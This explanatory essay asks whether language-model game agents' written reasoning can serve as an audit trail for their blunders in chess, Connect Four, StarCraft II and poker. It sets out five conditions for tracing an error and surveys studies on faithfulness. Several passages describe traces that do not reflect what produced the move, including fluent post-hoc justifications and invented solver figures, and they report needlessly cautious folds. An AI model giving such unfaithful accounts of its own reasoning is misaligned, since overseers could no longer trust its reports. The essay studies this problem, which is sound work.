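# Reasoning traces as an audit trail for game-agent errors, compared with opaque reinforcement-learning policies

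## Two kinds of game agent and the claim that one leaves a trail

A game agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, poker or StarCraft II. Researchers now build them mostly in two ways. They either train a neural network on the results of many games until it wins, or take a language model, a network trained to continue text, describe the position to it in words, and have it answer with a move. Language-model agents usually write out some reasoning before choosing a move. A common claim is that when such an agent blunders, a person can read this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, to find out why, whereas a network trained to win leaves no such record.

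The stronger claim is that the trace is an audit trail, a record from which a third party can establish what went wrong, at which step, and why. The worry is that the trace is output from the same model that made the mistake. Games are a good place to examine this because the rules are exact and, for many positions, an engine or simple arithmetic supplies a reference signal, a quantity that anyone can compute without relying on the agent's own account.

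### How a network learns to win

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In a learned policy, that rule is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. At first the probabilities are close to random. The network then trains through self-play, meaning it plays against itself or earlier copies of itself. Each game ends with a single number, the reward, which is typically +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights so that moves from won games become more likely in similar positions and moves from lost games less likely.

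A single number at the end of a long game gives little information about individual moves, since a lost game of forty moves may contain thirty-eight good ones. Most systems therefore train the network to also output a value estimate, which predicts the final result from the current position. If the estimate drops sharply after a move, the move was probably bad, and training can use that without waiting for the game to end. Many programs also search several steps ahead from each candidate move, compare the value estimates where those lines stop, and prefer the move whose lines end with the best estimates.

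AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined all of this. As Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen describe it in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), it used search to get better evaluations than the network could produce at a glance, then trained the network to reproduce those evaluations without the search, and repeated the cycle. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity that training drives down for each position is

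(z − v)² − Σₐ s(a) log p(a)

Here z is the final result of the game, v is the value estimate, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and s(a) is the share of the search that went into move a. The squared term shrinks as v gets closer to z. Training on the sum moves p(a) towards s(a).

The training reward has no term for the reasons behind a move. A network that finds the right move for reasons no human could follow scores the same as one that uses textbook reasoning. A clear explanation would not raise its score, and the network has no output for giving one. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, started from human replays rather than random play, but its later training rewarded winning in the same way.

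Bhaskar and colleagues call modern chess engines "silent experts". They work with a 240-million-parameter network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project that plays at a near-superhuman level without any search. For each position, it gives a probability for every legal move and the odds of a win, a draw and a loss. If it loses a rook by mistake, the record shows the move, how strongly the network preferred it, and how it rated its chances at the time. Analysis of the network's internals can add to this, but the record includes no written reason for the move.

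### How a language model plays, and what the log keeps

In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe a common loop for these agents. A perception interface turns the state of the game into something the model can read, and a memory system adds what the agent needs from earlier in the game or from previous games. The model then writes a reasoning trace, which may include plans, explanations or criticism of its own ideas. An action interface turns the resulting text into a legal move, the move changes the game, and the loop repeats. They contrast this with older agents, which use a fixed or learned mapping directly from state to action.

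Kaggle's Game Arena, a public platform where language models play each other, shows the loop in its simplest form. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model playing chess receives the position in a standard one-line notation and the list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves. The prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and to finish with the move on a line that the software can extract. If the move is illegal, the software reports only that it was illegal and allows up to three more attempts. If those also fail, the model loses the game.

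Their poker prompt goes further and requires an explicit reasoning trace built on professional concepts such as position and pot odds, because in pilot runs without that instruction the models often gave no strategic justification. The trace exists because the researchers asked for it, and they also chose its vocabulary. If a model mentions pot odds after being told to, that does not show that pot odds influenced its decision.

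Platforms differ in what they log. Game Reasoning Arena, an open framework in which language models play tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, simplified poker and other small games, was designed with reasoning traces in mind. Its documentation page, *Reasoning Traces Analysis*, describes a database table with one row per move, recording the game, episode, turn, board, reasoning text, action and timestamp. Researchers can filter the table, count words, or automatically sort the reasoning into seven categories such as "blocking" and "opponent modeling". A ready-made query retrieves every move from lost games. A comment in the code describes these games as lost "despite good reasoning", but the query doesn't check the quality of the reasoning.

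*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025), which announces the platform, promises the model's "complete thought process" and prints a sample row from Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns and need four in a line. A small Llama model writes that it must stop its opponent, X, from building a vertical line in column 2, then plays column 3. But a piece there cannot block a vertical line in column 2. The platform numbers from zero (the centre square in its tic-tac-toe sample is 4), and on that count X does have two pieces stacked at the top of column 2. If the model was counting from one instead, its sentence about column 2 is false, because X has a single piece there. X also holds three squares on a rising diagonal that a piece high in column 3 would complete, which the model's text never mentions.

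This sample is evidence for the claim as much as against it. Anyone with the printed board can find the mismatch in a minute or two, and could not have found it from a list of move probabilities. The row does not show why the model played column 3, though the written plan evidently wasn't the whole reason.

### The claim in StarCraft II

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) makes an early and explicit version of the claim. In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, players gather resources, build bases and direct armies while most of the map is hidden. Ma and colleagues built TextStarCraft II, an environment that converts the game state into text and text commands into actions. Their agent summarizes several successive observations, reasons about the summary under set headings (the state of the game, its own situation, the enemy's strategy, suggestions)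 and ends with a numbered list of decisions. The software then extracts the actions by matching patterns in the text. Scripts handle fine control, such as where to place a building or which enemy to shoot.

In a section on interpretability, Ma and colleagues compare this agent with AlphaStar, starting with a pair of examples about foresight. AlphaStar, playing Zerg, builds no Spore Crawlers, the Zerg's anti-air structures, and a strong human opponent's Oracles, fast flying raiders, do heavy damage. In a separate example, the language-model agent, playing Protoss, does better. In its log at five minutes, it lists the enemy buildings it has seen, including a Roach Warren, and infers an early attack by Roaches, a sturdy ground unit. It then recommends defensive structures and orders a Photon Cannon and a Shield Battery.

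Their other examples concern the choice of army. AlphaStar keeps producing units that do not suit the enemy's army. In one case it builds large numbers of Corruptors, which fight in the air, against an army that is nearly all on the ground. According to its log at nine minutes, their agent identifies a ground-based enemy of Roaches, Hydralisks and Swarm Hosts and orders research into Psionic Storm, an area attack that hurts massed ground troops. Ma and colleagues conclude that a transparent decision process gives their agent more successful outcomes than AlphaStar's "opaque strategies".

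The logs are pleasant to read, and the inference from a Roach Warren to Roaches is sound, but the comparison is weak. The authors chose the replays and give no count of how often either player anticipates or misses a threat. The opponents also differ. AlphaStar plays a human of Master level, one rank below Grandmaster, in four of its five examples, while the agent plays the game's built-in AI in every example that names an opponent. Against that AI, which has ten difficulty levels, the agent won 12 of 20 games at level 5 with GPT-4 and about 8% at level 6 with GPT-3.5. It is hard to conclude from a handful of screenshots that an agent of this strength has better judgment than AlphaStar.

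Ma and colleagues found the AlphaStar mistakes by watching replays, without any reasoning from the network. They could tell what AlphaStar failed to build, when, and what the consequences were, but not why it made these mistakes.

They also did not test whether the agent's logged text caused its moves. The closest test compared two prompts, and a longer, more structured set of headings raised the win rate at level 5 from 0 to 50%. That is decent evidence that the prompt affects play, but the longer prompt also told the model to make specific suggestions and to choose feasible actions from a given list, so the gain may not have come from the analysis. Nor can an average over games show whether the line on Roaches led to the Photon Cannon. Another result is evidence against such a link. Ma and colleagues trained smaller open models on only the inputs and outputs from GPT-3.5's game logs, with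 the reasoning removed. One of these, with 1.8 billion parameters, won 5 of 10 games against a human of Gold rank. So a model can learn to issue respectable orders from such logs without writing the analysis that originally preceded them.

### The readable player is often the weaker one

The gap in strength between the two kinds of agent has narrowed since 2023, but specialised programs were still well ahead in the tests published in 2026.

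In chess, Bhaskar and colleagues estimate a rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster's online blitz rating is 2730. Their own model, Queen, reaches 2697 and explains its moves in prose. It does this by combining the two kinds of agent in a single system. A small language model draws on the internal representations of the Leela network, which produces no text itself.

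Connect Four is a harsher test because mathematicians solved the game in 1988 (the first player can force a win). *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 against a search program that has no learned network and judges positions by playing them out at random, 5,000 simulations at a time. Each model played ten games and won none. They made 10.3 moves per game on average, compared with about twenty per player when both sides play perfectly. With so few games, the confidence interval for each model's win rate runs up to 28%. The same models beat a random player every time and played the matchstick game Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly.

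Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that language models have improved dramatically at two-player no-limit poker in recent years, but that every model they tested without special preparation played far below their superhuman program. Preparation may change that. *PokerSkill* (2026) argues that models can play at expert level when they receive relevant pieces of a written skill library at each decision. Its experiments include a version that applies the library's rules without a language model. This is a sensible control, because if the rules largely determine the move, the model's trace covers only the last stage of the decision.

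The gap is widest in StarCraft, though the contest is slightly different. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), language models get an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft with its Brood War expansion. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won 7% of their games against three top human-written bots. The model reasons while it writes the code but doesn't run during the game, so individual moves have no reasoning traces.

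Several of these tests used models that their makers have since replaced. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models over ten games on Game Arena up to November 2026. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is 216 points above GPT-5.4, which gives it an expected score of about 78% against that model. But the ratings compare language models only with one another, so they don't measure how much of the gap to the engines remains.

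A weak player makes mistakes that a competent reader can recognise, such as an illegal move or a missed threat. If its errors turn out to be easy to explain, that may be partly because they are obvious, rather than because the trace is informative. Nobody can infer from them how easy it would be to understand a superhuman player's rare mistakes if it wrote its reasoning down.

### Five conditions

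The claim that a trace makes an error traceable bundles together several things that can come apart. For a given mistake in a given game, all of these have to hold:

1. The log contains the full trace, and the agent wrote it before the move.
2. An auditor can check the steps of the trace against the game.
3. The move follows from the conclusion that the agent wrote.
4. The written steps influenced the choice.
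5. Correcting the faulty step would have changed the result.

A reader can check the first three conditions with only the log and the rules of the game. Testing the fourth, influence, requires altering or blocking the text and seeing whether the move changes. Researchers call this faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the decision. To test the fifth, someone has to return to the position, replace the wrong step and move with the right step and the move it calls for, and play on. The correction includes the move because changing a step that had no influence on the agent would leave its move unchanged, and the fifth condition would then fail whenever the fourth did.

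The five-minute log in StarCraft II meets some of these conditions. The text precedes the orders, a replay can confirm the Roach Warren, and the decision to build a Photon Cannon follows reasonably from the analysis. Ma and colleagues give no evidence on the last two conditions, and the log records a success, so there was no mistake to trace.

### One poker hand, six ways

A constructed hand of Texas hold'em illustrates the conditions. Each player has two private cards, both players share five face-up cards, and the best five-card combination wins. The agent holds the eight and seven of hearts. Four of the five shared cards have been dealt: the king and two of hearts, the jack of clubs and the four of spades. One more heart would give the agent a flush, five cards of one suit. The opponent bets their last 30 chips, which brings the pot to 90. The agent can call for 30 or fold.

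Whether the agent should call depends on the pot odds and its equity. The pot odds are the cost of the call divided by the pot after the call, 30/120, or 25%. The agent's equity is its expected share of the pot if the hand is played to the end. With no further betting possible, a call makes money when the equity is above 25% and loses money below that.

The agent writes that nine hearts remain and that its equity is 35%, above the required 25%, so it calls. Those figures give an expected gain of 0.35 × 120 − 30 = 12 chips. The opponent actually holds the king and jack of spades, for two pair. Nine hearts do remain, but the jack of hearts would give the opponent a full house, which beats a flush. That leaves 8 winning cards among the 44 that neither player can see, so the agent's equity is about 18% and the call loses 30 − 0.18 × 120 = 8.4 chips on average.

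The agent could not have known about the jack, but even without that information, nine hearts among 46 unseen cards gave it just under a 20% chance of completing the flush, still too little to call. The 35% figure is the correct chance when two cards are still to come, 1 − (38/47 × 37/46), so the agent apparently used the figure for the previous round. Suppose that the log holds this text from before the call, and that the agent folds when researchers replace 35% with 18% and let it continue. Then all five conditions hold, and the auditor knows which step was wrong, the probable cause and how much the error lost.

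The agent might reason exactly as before while the platform saves only the cards, the bets and the call, perhaps with a note the model wrote afterwards about drawing to a flush at a fair price. Anyone could still compute that the call was bad, but the 35% that explains it would be lost, leaving the auditor about where they would be with a learned policy. This happens in practice. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition with 29,571 recorded games, lists observations, actions, rewards and metadata in its dataset but does not mention reasoning. On Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues store explanations where they are available. Rada and Lisý worked from summaries of their models' reasoning, and a summary can easily omit the line with the wrong number.

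Suppose the agent writes that this opponent bluffs often enough in such spots to raise its equity to 35%. The text is on record, the call follows from it, and without that belief the agent would have folded and saved its chips. But how often this opponent bluffs can't be calculated from the cards. Game Arena shows both players' cards after every hand, so an auditor could gather some evidence over a hundred hands, but one hand isn't enough to settle the question. The auditor can therefore tell that the belief led to the call but may not be able to tell whether it was a mistake.

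*The move contradicts the reasoning.* This time the agent calculates correctly. It writes 18%, notes that this is below 25%, concludes that it should fold, and then calls. This mismatch between sound stated reasoning and the action taken is a knowing-doing gap, and the Connect Four sample looks somewhat similar. The text may still have influenced the choice. If the opponent had had chips left to match a raise, the agent might have raised after writing 35% but only called after writing 18%. In that case, the number would have affected the choice even though the choice contradicted the conclusion. An auditor can locate the error precisely, between the last line of reasoning and the move, but will find no reason for it in the text.

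*The written reasoning does not affect the action.* An agent that calls with every flush draw, whatever figure it writes, could produce the original trace, with its 35% and its call. It would still call if the 35% were changed to 18%. Its log is identical, word for word, to that of the agent whose error the auditor traced successfully, so the same check finds the same wrong number. The natural diagnosis is that the agent confused one card to come with two, but teaching it the right percentage would not stop it from calling and losing 8.4 chips each time. This is the most awkward of the five failures because the log shows no sign of it.

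*The error costs nothing.* If the pot is still 90 but the call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/100, or 10%. The agent still estimates its chance of winning at 35%, so it calls with an expected gain of 25 chips. At the correct 18%, the expected gain is 8 chips. The trace records the mistake, and the estimate did influence the choice, since an estimate of 5% would have led to a fold. But the corrected estimate leads to the same call and the same result.

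Game Arena plays poker in episodes of 100 hands with a big blind, the larger forced bet, of 2 chips, so the loss of 8.4 chips in the original hand is 4.2 big blinds. GPT-5 mini, the weakest player in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tournament, lost about 95 big blinds per hundred hands. An auditor who found this one call in a typical losing episode of that size would have a full explanation of an error that caused less than a twentieth of the loss.

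## Errors that can be read in the text: wrong facts, wrong inferences, wrong moves

A reader who checks a trace against the game can find three kinds of mistake. The agent may start from a wrong fact, such as a misread card or a bad estimate of its equity. It may draw a conclusion that does not follow from correct facts. Or it may reach a sound conclusion and then make a move that does not match it.

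In the flush hand, the 35% was a wrong fact, which an odds calculator would fix. A calculator would not help the agent that worked out 18% and called anyway, so the fix depends on which line of the trace is wrong. Researchers often use "knowing-doing gap" for any failure that comes after the facts, whether the error is in the conclusion or in the move. This is a large part of why their figures for the gap range from under 1% to over 70%.

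### Wrong facts

Some facts are easy for a program to check. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) splits each decision in eight games, including Othello, Connect Four, Pong and Texas hold'em, into two or three smaller questions with definite answers. In Surround, where each player steers a growing line and tries not to crash, the model has to report what is in the four neighbouring cells, list its available moves, and judge whether they lead to a path of at least ten free cells. It writes each answer in a fixed format before moving, and software compares it with the true answer.

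Seventeen models from 2024 or earlier played twenty matches per pairing. GPT-4o's answers had the highest average score, 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model scored above 0.19 on the Connect Four questions. So these traces contained many false statements, and a program could find them without interpreting prose.

It is harder to tell which of these errors lost games. On average across all eight games, models with better answers also had better results, but the link is weaker in individual games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 on the Pong questions but only 0.12 for results, on a scale from −1 to 1. It calculated where the ball would arrive and tried to centre its paddle there, although the prompt specified using the paddle's corner. The game does not always allow exact centring, so the paddle moved back and forth around the spot and sometimes missed the ball.

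In Texas hold'em, LLaMA3.1-70b sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, a much stronger hand, then bet heavily and lost all its chips. In the score for its answers, that misreading counts the same as any other. Gemini-Pro scored only 0.10 on the poker questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.70, yet Gemini-Pro's results in play were slightly better (0.40 against 0.37). Luck may account for some of this, but Lin and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, while competent at judging their chances, often folded too early. Sometimes they folded when they could have checked, which would have kept them in the hand, with a chance at the pot, without paying.

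### Wrong inferences from right facts

Many facts in poker are estimates, so a checker must also decide how far off an estimate can be before it counts as wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) makes this judgement for every decision in a simulated Texas hold'em game. Four copies of the same model play at one table, and each must write four labelled lines before acting: EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION. The prompt supplies the wording of the RULE line: fold when equity is below the pot odds, raise when it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call in between. A program then estimates the hand's equity independently by dealing out the unseen cards 500 times, and applies a nearly identical rule to get a reference action.

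Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, produced 1,928 readable decisions over 150 hands, and 62.1% of them matched the reference. Of the 731 that did not, 653 had all four lines in readable form. Wang divides these as follows:

- In 37.8%, the stated equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value.
- In 33.4%, the inputs were plausible, but the decision did not follow from them under the rule the model had just written down.
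- The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases, close to a threshold.

A tolerance of 0.15 is generous. If the true equity is 18% and the pot odds are 25%, an agent that writes 32% has turned a fold into a raise, but its estimate still counts as correct. So the share of wrong facts could well be higher than 37.8%.

In one logged hand, Haiku misapplies a rule. It writes an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, as when a call of 10 brings the pot to 60. At those odds, the rule implies a raise for any equity above 0.217. Haiku copies out the rule but writes "call", explaining that a raise is not justified given "the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". An auditor can see the inputs, the rule, the exact line where the decision departs from them, and the reason Haiku gives.

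It is less clear whether the call was bad poker. Pot odds alone can't determine whether a raise would earn more than a call, because that depends on how the opponents respond and what they hold. Wang describes the rule as a simplified heuristic and correctly points out that checking the four lines against each other works whatever the best move is. But the agent copied the rule from the prompt rather than choosing it, and its remark about marginal strength may be closer to its real reason for calling. The log shows that Haiku failed to follow an instruction, but not that following it would have won more chips.

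Wang found that 99.5% of the 218 misapplications were cautious, meaning that the rule implied a raise and Haiku called, checked or folded instead. Wang argues that an agent that simply could not compare two numbers would err in both directions about equally.

That would hold if the rule left equal room for cautious and bold errors. But no action is bolder than a raise, so when the rule implies a raise, every error counts as cautious. Suppose the rule implied a raise in 90% of decisions and a fold in the rest, and an agent broke it at random, at the same rate in both cases. Then 90% of its errors would look cautious even though the agent had no bias toward caution.

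Players can often check for free because nobody has bet. The pot odds are then zero, so the rule implies a raise with any equity above 5%, which almost every hand has. Checking a weak hand there is ordinary poker, but Wang's method counts it as a risk-averse error. The average size of the errors is consistent with such checks. The stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, and checking for free with 24% equity gives exactly that margin.

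Wang does not report how often the rule implied a raise. When there is a bet to call, the rule often implies a fold. In Wang's sample prompt, a call costs 10 with 15 in the pot, so the pot odds are 40%, while an average hand against two opponents has an equity of about 33%. If such cases were common, 99.5% would be strong evidence of caution after all. Separating the 218 cases by whether a free check was available would largely settle the question. For now, the needless folds in GAMEBoT are better evidence that some models are too cautious, because they are mistakes under any sensible rule. Lin and colleagues do not count these folds, however.

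Wang also tried a fix, giving two of the four seats an extra instruction to apply the rule mechanically, add no caveats about the quality of the hand, and raise whenever the numbers required it, "even with a weak-looking hand". Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Wang takes this as evidence that hedging overrides the rule. The result does show that Haiku can often make the comparison when told to. But an instruction to raise will produce more raises whatever the reason for the earlier calls, so the experiment is weak evidence about what caused the errors.

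DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its readable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. Both models played under the same rule, so the frequency of raises may explain the direction of Haiku's errors but does not easily explain their number. Just over half of DeepSeek's errors were bad equity estimates, and four-fifths of its large misestimates were too low. An agent that underrates its hands will also play timidly, even if it never breaks the rule, so DeepSeek's caution may show up in the EQUITY line instead.

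DeepSeek reasons in a separate field before writing the four lines, so by then it may already have chosen a move and could pick figures to fit it. Wang also had to exclude the 38% of responses in which the model failed to produce the labelled answer.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, found a much higher rate of failure in a simpler setting. Their task is a multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average payoff, and tries to collect as much as possible. A good player has to try every button before settling on one. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to use a standard method that gives each button the value

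average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player has tried only a few times, and it is infinite for a button with no presses. The model was to write out the method, compute the values and press the button with the highest one.

The agent correctly calculated which button was right in about nine out of ten steps. After these correct calculations, it pressed that button only 24% of the time. In 64% of cases, it greedily pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

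Schmied and colleagues describe this as a model that knows what to do but cannot act on it, but in their printed example the model acts on a wrong conclusion. After eleven presses of blue or green, Gemma gives blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47, and every other button infinity. It then writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. (The value for blue is also wrong. The formula gives about 1.58, but this doesn't change which buttons have the highest value.) Gemma then explains that green's value is "high enough to warrant another try", which is much like Haiku's remark about marginal strength. In both traces, the model follows a loose verbal judgement instead of a rule it has just written down.

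Several rewordings of the prompt, including hints that an infinite value beats any other, made little difference. In the same study, a smaller Gemma model trained on tic-tac-toe improved a lot, but the gap was measured only on bandits.

Free-form traces without labelled lines need human readers. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with secretly altered rules and asked them to work out the rules. Two annotators sorted the failures by stage. A model could break the task into the wrong questions (decomposition), answer a question wrongly (solving), or stop reasoning and answer too early or too late (summarising). Depending on the game and the model, 79–95% of failures were in the solving stage. The most common kind was arithmetic on things that are not numbers, such as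 card suits.

This is mildly encouraging for an auditor, because a wrong answer is easier to spot than a question the model failed to ask. But the solving category mixes errors of fact with errors of inference, since it includes both inventing a rule that nothing in the transcript supports and generalising from too few examples. The task also has no moves, so these results don't show whether models act on their conclusions.

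### Moves that contradict the conclusion

Wang measured the last step, from conclusion to action, in two ways. The first method searched the model's prose for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the model's conclusion. By this measure, the action didn't match the conclusion in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When the second method took the conclusion from the DECISION line instead, the mismatch rate dropped to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. DeepSeek's rate by the second method was 1.4%.

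The phrase search fails because people and models mention moves they don't intend to make. An agent might write, "It is best to call here. Against a single opponent I should raise," and then call. The search picks out "raise" and wrongly records a contradiction. It also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

The widths of the confidence intervals imply that Haiku's higher figure comes from about 200 decisions under a general step-by-step prompt and its lower figure from the roughly 1,900 decisions with four labelled lines, so the two do not quite measure the same thing. Flash-Lite's figures both fit a single set of 441 decisions, which makes its drop from 22.0% to 1.8% the cleaner comparison. That drop is still large, so reading contradictions from free text is likely to produce many false positives.

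The low figures also offer limited reassurance, because the model writes the action in machine-readable form almost immediately after its decision and only has to repeat a word. If a trace argued for folding throughout but ended with "DECISION: raise", and the model then raised, this test would not detect the error. To catch it, an auditor has to compare the decision with the reasoning above it, which is where Wang found Haiku's misapplied rules.

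Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, report a knowing-doing gap in every model they scored, which seems to conflict with Wang's result. The models played two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and Leduc hold'em, a miniature version with a six-card deck. Their opponents were three learned policies and a solver, a program that computes a strategy close to equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. None of the eight models beat the solver in either game. Over 100 games of Leduc, they lost between 8 chips (GPT-4o and o4-mini) and 114 chips (Qwen2.5-3B) to it. Some did well against the learned policies. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, won 41.5 chips from one and 60.5 from another, and lost 22 to the third.

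To find out why the models lost, Dai and colleagues read their traces and identified three flaws: relying on rough rules of thumb, getting facts wrong, and acting against their own reasoning. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 traces from each of five models on each flaw, from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). The average scores for consistency between reasoning and action ranged from 1.53 to 1.88.

These scores are hard to turn into a rate of contradictions, because the judge gives a 0 when the reasoning clearly points to a different action but a 1 when it is mixed or ambiguous. o4-mini's average of 1.85 in Leduc could mean that three traces in twenty were mixed or ambiguous and none contradicted the move, or that 7.5% of traces contradicted it outright. For Qwen2.5-3B, which averaged 1.53, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 23%. The stronger models' scores are therefore compatible with Wang's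 figures, though 20 traces per model could hardly rule those figures out.

There is not much evidence that the judge is reliable either. Dai and colleagues adjusted its instructions until its scores matched their own on a small set of examples. They then gave it 20 professional-style traces prepared with GPT-5, and all 20 got full marks. This shows that polished traces score well, but not that the judge would detect a contradiction in one.

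The main example Dai and colleagues give of a gap between reasoning and action contains factual errors but no such gap. Qwen2.5-3B holds the two of clubs and the ten of hearts. They write that it recognises a fold as the best move and then raises, but in the printed trace it concludes that raising is optimal. It also wrongly calls the hand a suited connector, meaning two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks, and gives each player 50 chips when they started with 100.

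In a GPT-4o trace from the same paper, the model holds a king and a ten, with an equity of about 60%. It writes that the hand is too weak to continue profitably and that folding would avoid marginal situations. It then writes that the optimal decision is to call, but folds. The fold contradicts this conclusion but follows from the argument before it. A reader can see that something went wrong between the hand and the fold, but has to decide which line contains the mistake.

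Much of the disagreement between these studies is therefore about definitions. Wang's lowest figures come from comparing a one-word conclusion with the action beside it. Dai and colleagues compare the entire trace with the action, so a muddled argument lowers the score even if the last line and the move agree. Schmied and colleagues skip the stated conclusion and compare the calculation directly with the button chosen, and they find a mismatch in 76% of cases where the calculation is correct.

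Models also differ in how often they start from correct inputs but make a choice that does not follow from them. This happened in 3.1% of all decisions for DeepSeek-Reasoner, 11.3% for Haiku and 69% for Gemma2 27B. Wang counts only decisions that also departed from the reference action, which lowers the first two figures, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Gemma2 is the oldest of the three models. It also faced a different task, in which it chose between an untried button and one that had already given a reward. Neither study ran its models on the other's task, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the game.

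### Better explanations without better play

A model's explanations can improve much faster than its play. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of GPT-5-mini explaining a solver's moves, then used reinforcement learning to reward each move according to the solver's assessment. In Leduc, the judge's score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, above o4-mini's 1.80. The score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, far below o4-mini's 1.56. The model's average loss to the four programs fell from 73 chips to 40.5, while o4-mini lost 2.6.

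Another version learned from the same kind of examples and then trained through self-play, rewarded only for game results. It explained its moves almost like a professional, scoring 1.89 for principled reasoning, but it played worse than before training, and its average loss grew to about 112 chips.

In one trace from the first of these models, the model holds a queen, the shared card is a king, and nobody has bet in this round. The legal moves are fold, check and raise. The model writes that the equilibrium strategy is to call with probability 1.0, cites tables of regret values, and calls. It had no solver or tables to consult, but it had learned from its training examples to write explanations full of solver output. A reader can spot this error because the move is illegal. If calling had been legal, the reader would have needed a solver to discover that the probability was made up.

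Dai and colleagues then gave the model a real solver. In ToolPoker, their final system, the model sends the solver a description of the position and gets back a recommended action, with equities and likely hands. Training rewards the model for choosing the solver's action. ToolPoker beat all three learned policies in both games. It lost only 3 chips to the solver in Leduc and 5 to the one in Texas hold'em, and its score for factual accuracy in Leduc rose to 1.95.

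The numbers in these traces are mostly right because the solver computes them, but the explanation does not produce the move. GPT-5-mini wrote the original training texts after seeing the solver's action probabilities and being told to explain the chosen action. If the solver recommended a bad move, the model would presumably justify it just as fluently. When Dai and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action, the score for principled reasoning fell only from 1.96 to 1.89, but the system's loss to the solver in Leduc rose from 3 chips to 54.5.

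ToolPoker's log is still useful, mainly because it records the exchange with the solver. Dai and colleagues found that the model sometimes describes the position wrongly in its query and sometimes does not play the action the solver returns. An auditor can check the log for both errors without relying on the model's explanation. The sample they print from the training data already has such a mismatch. In its text, each player has contributed 10 chips to the pot, but the query gives 6. The query also lists raise, fold and check as the legal moves, but the final answer is a call.

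## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

As ToolPoker shows, an explanation can be accurate and match the move even if it didn't produce the move. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation.

They also rule out two ways to test for faithfulness. Human readers can't judge it, because anyone who knew the model's process well enough to compare it with the explanation would not need the explanation. Correct answers can't serve as the standard either, because a test has to work equally well on a model's mistakes, which are what an audit of blunders examines.

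### What faithfulness is not

Suppose a language model playing Black captures a knight with its bishop. It writes that the knight was the only piece guarding White's pawn on e5, so Black can take the pawn next. The analysis is correct, a strong player would find it convincing, and the move follows from it. But the explanation isn't faithful, because this model makes every even trade it can and would have captured the knight even if three pieces had guarded the pawn.

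A faithful explanation can also lack any of these qualities. If the model had written "I trade whenever I can", the explanation would have been faithful but persuaded nobody that the move was good. The 35% figure in the flush hand was wrong, but it was a faithful part of the explanation if changing it would have changed the call. A move can also contradict the written conclusion even when the estimate behind that conclusion influenced the choice.

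An auditor also cannot infer faithfulness from whether an answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared unfaithfulness scores for right and wrong answers and found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and correctness across datasets and models.

Usefulness for prediction is closer to faithfulness, and some researchers use it as a measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed a second model one question and the first model's answer, then asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

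(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about medical, financial and moral cases, the score ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5–15% of the models' own explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

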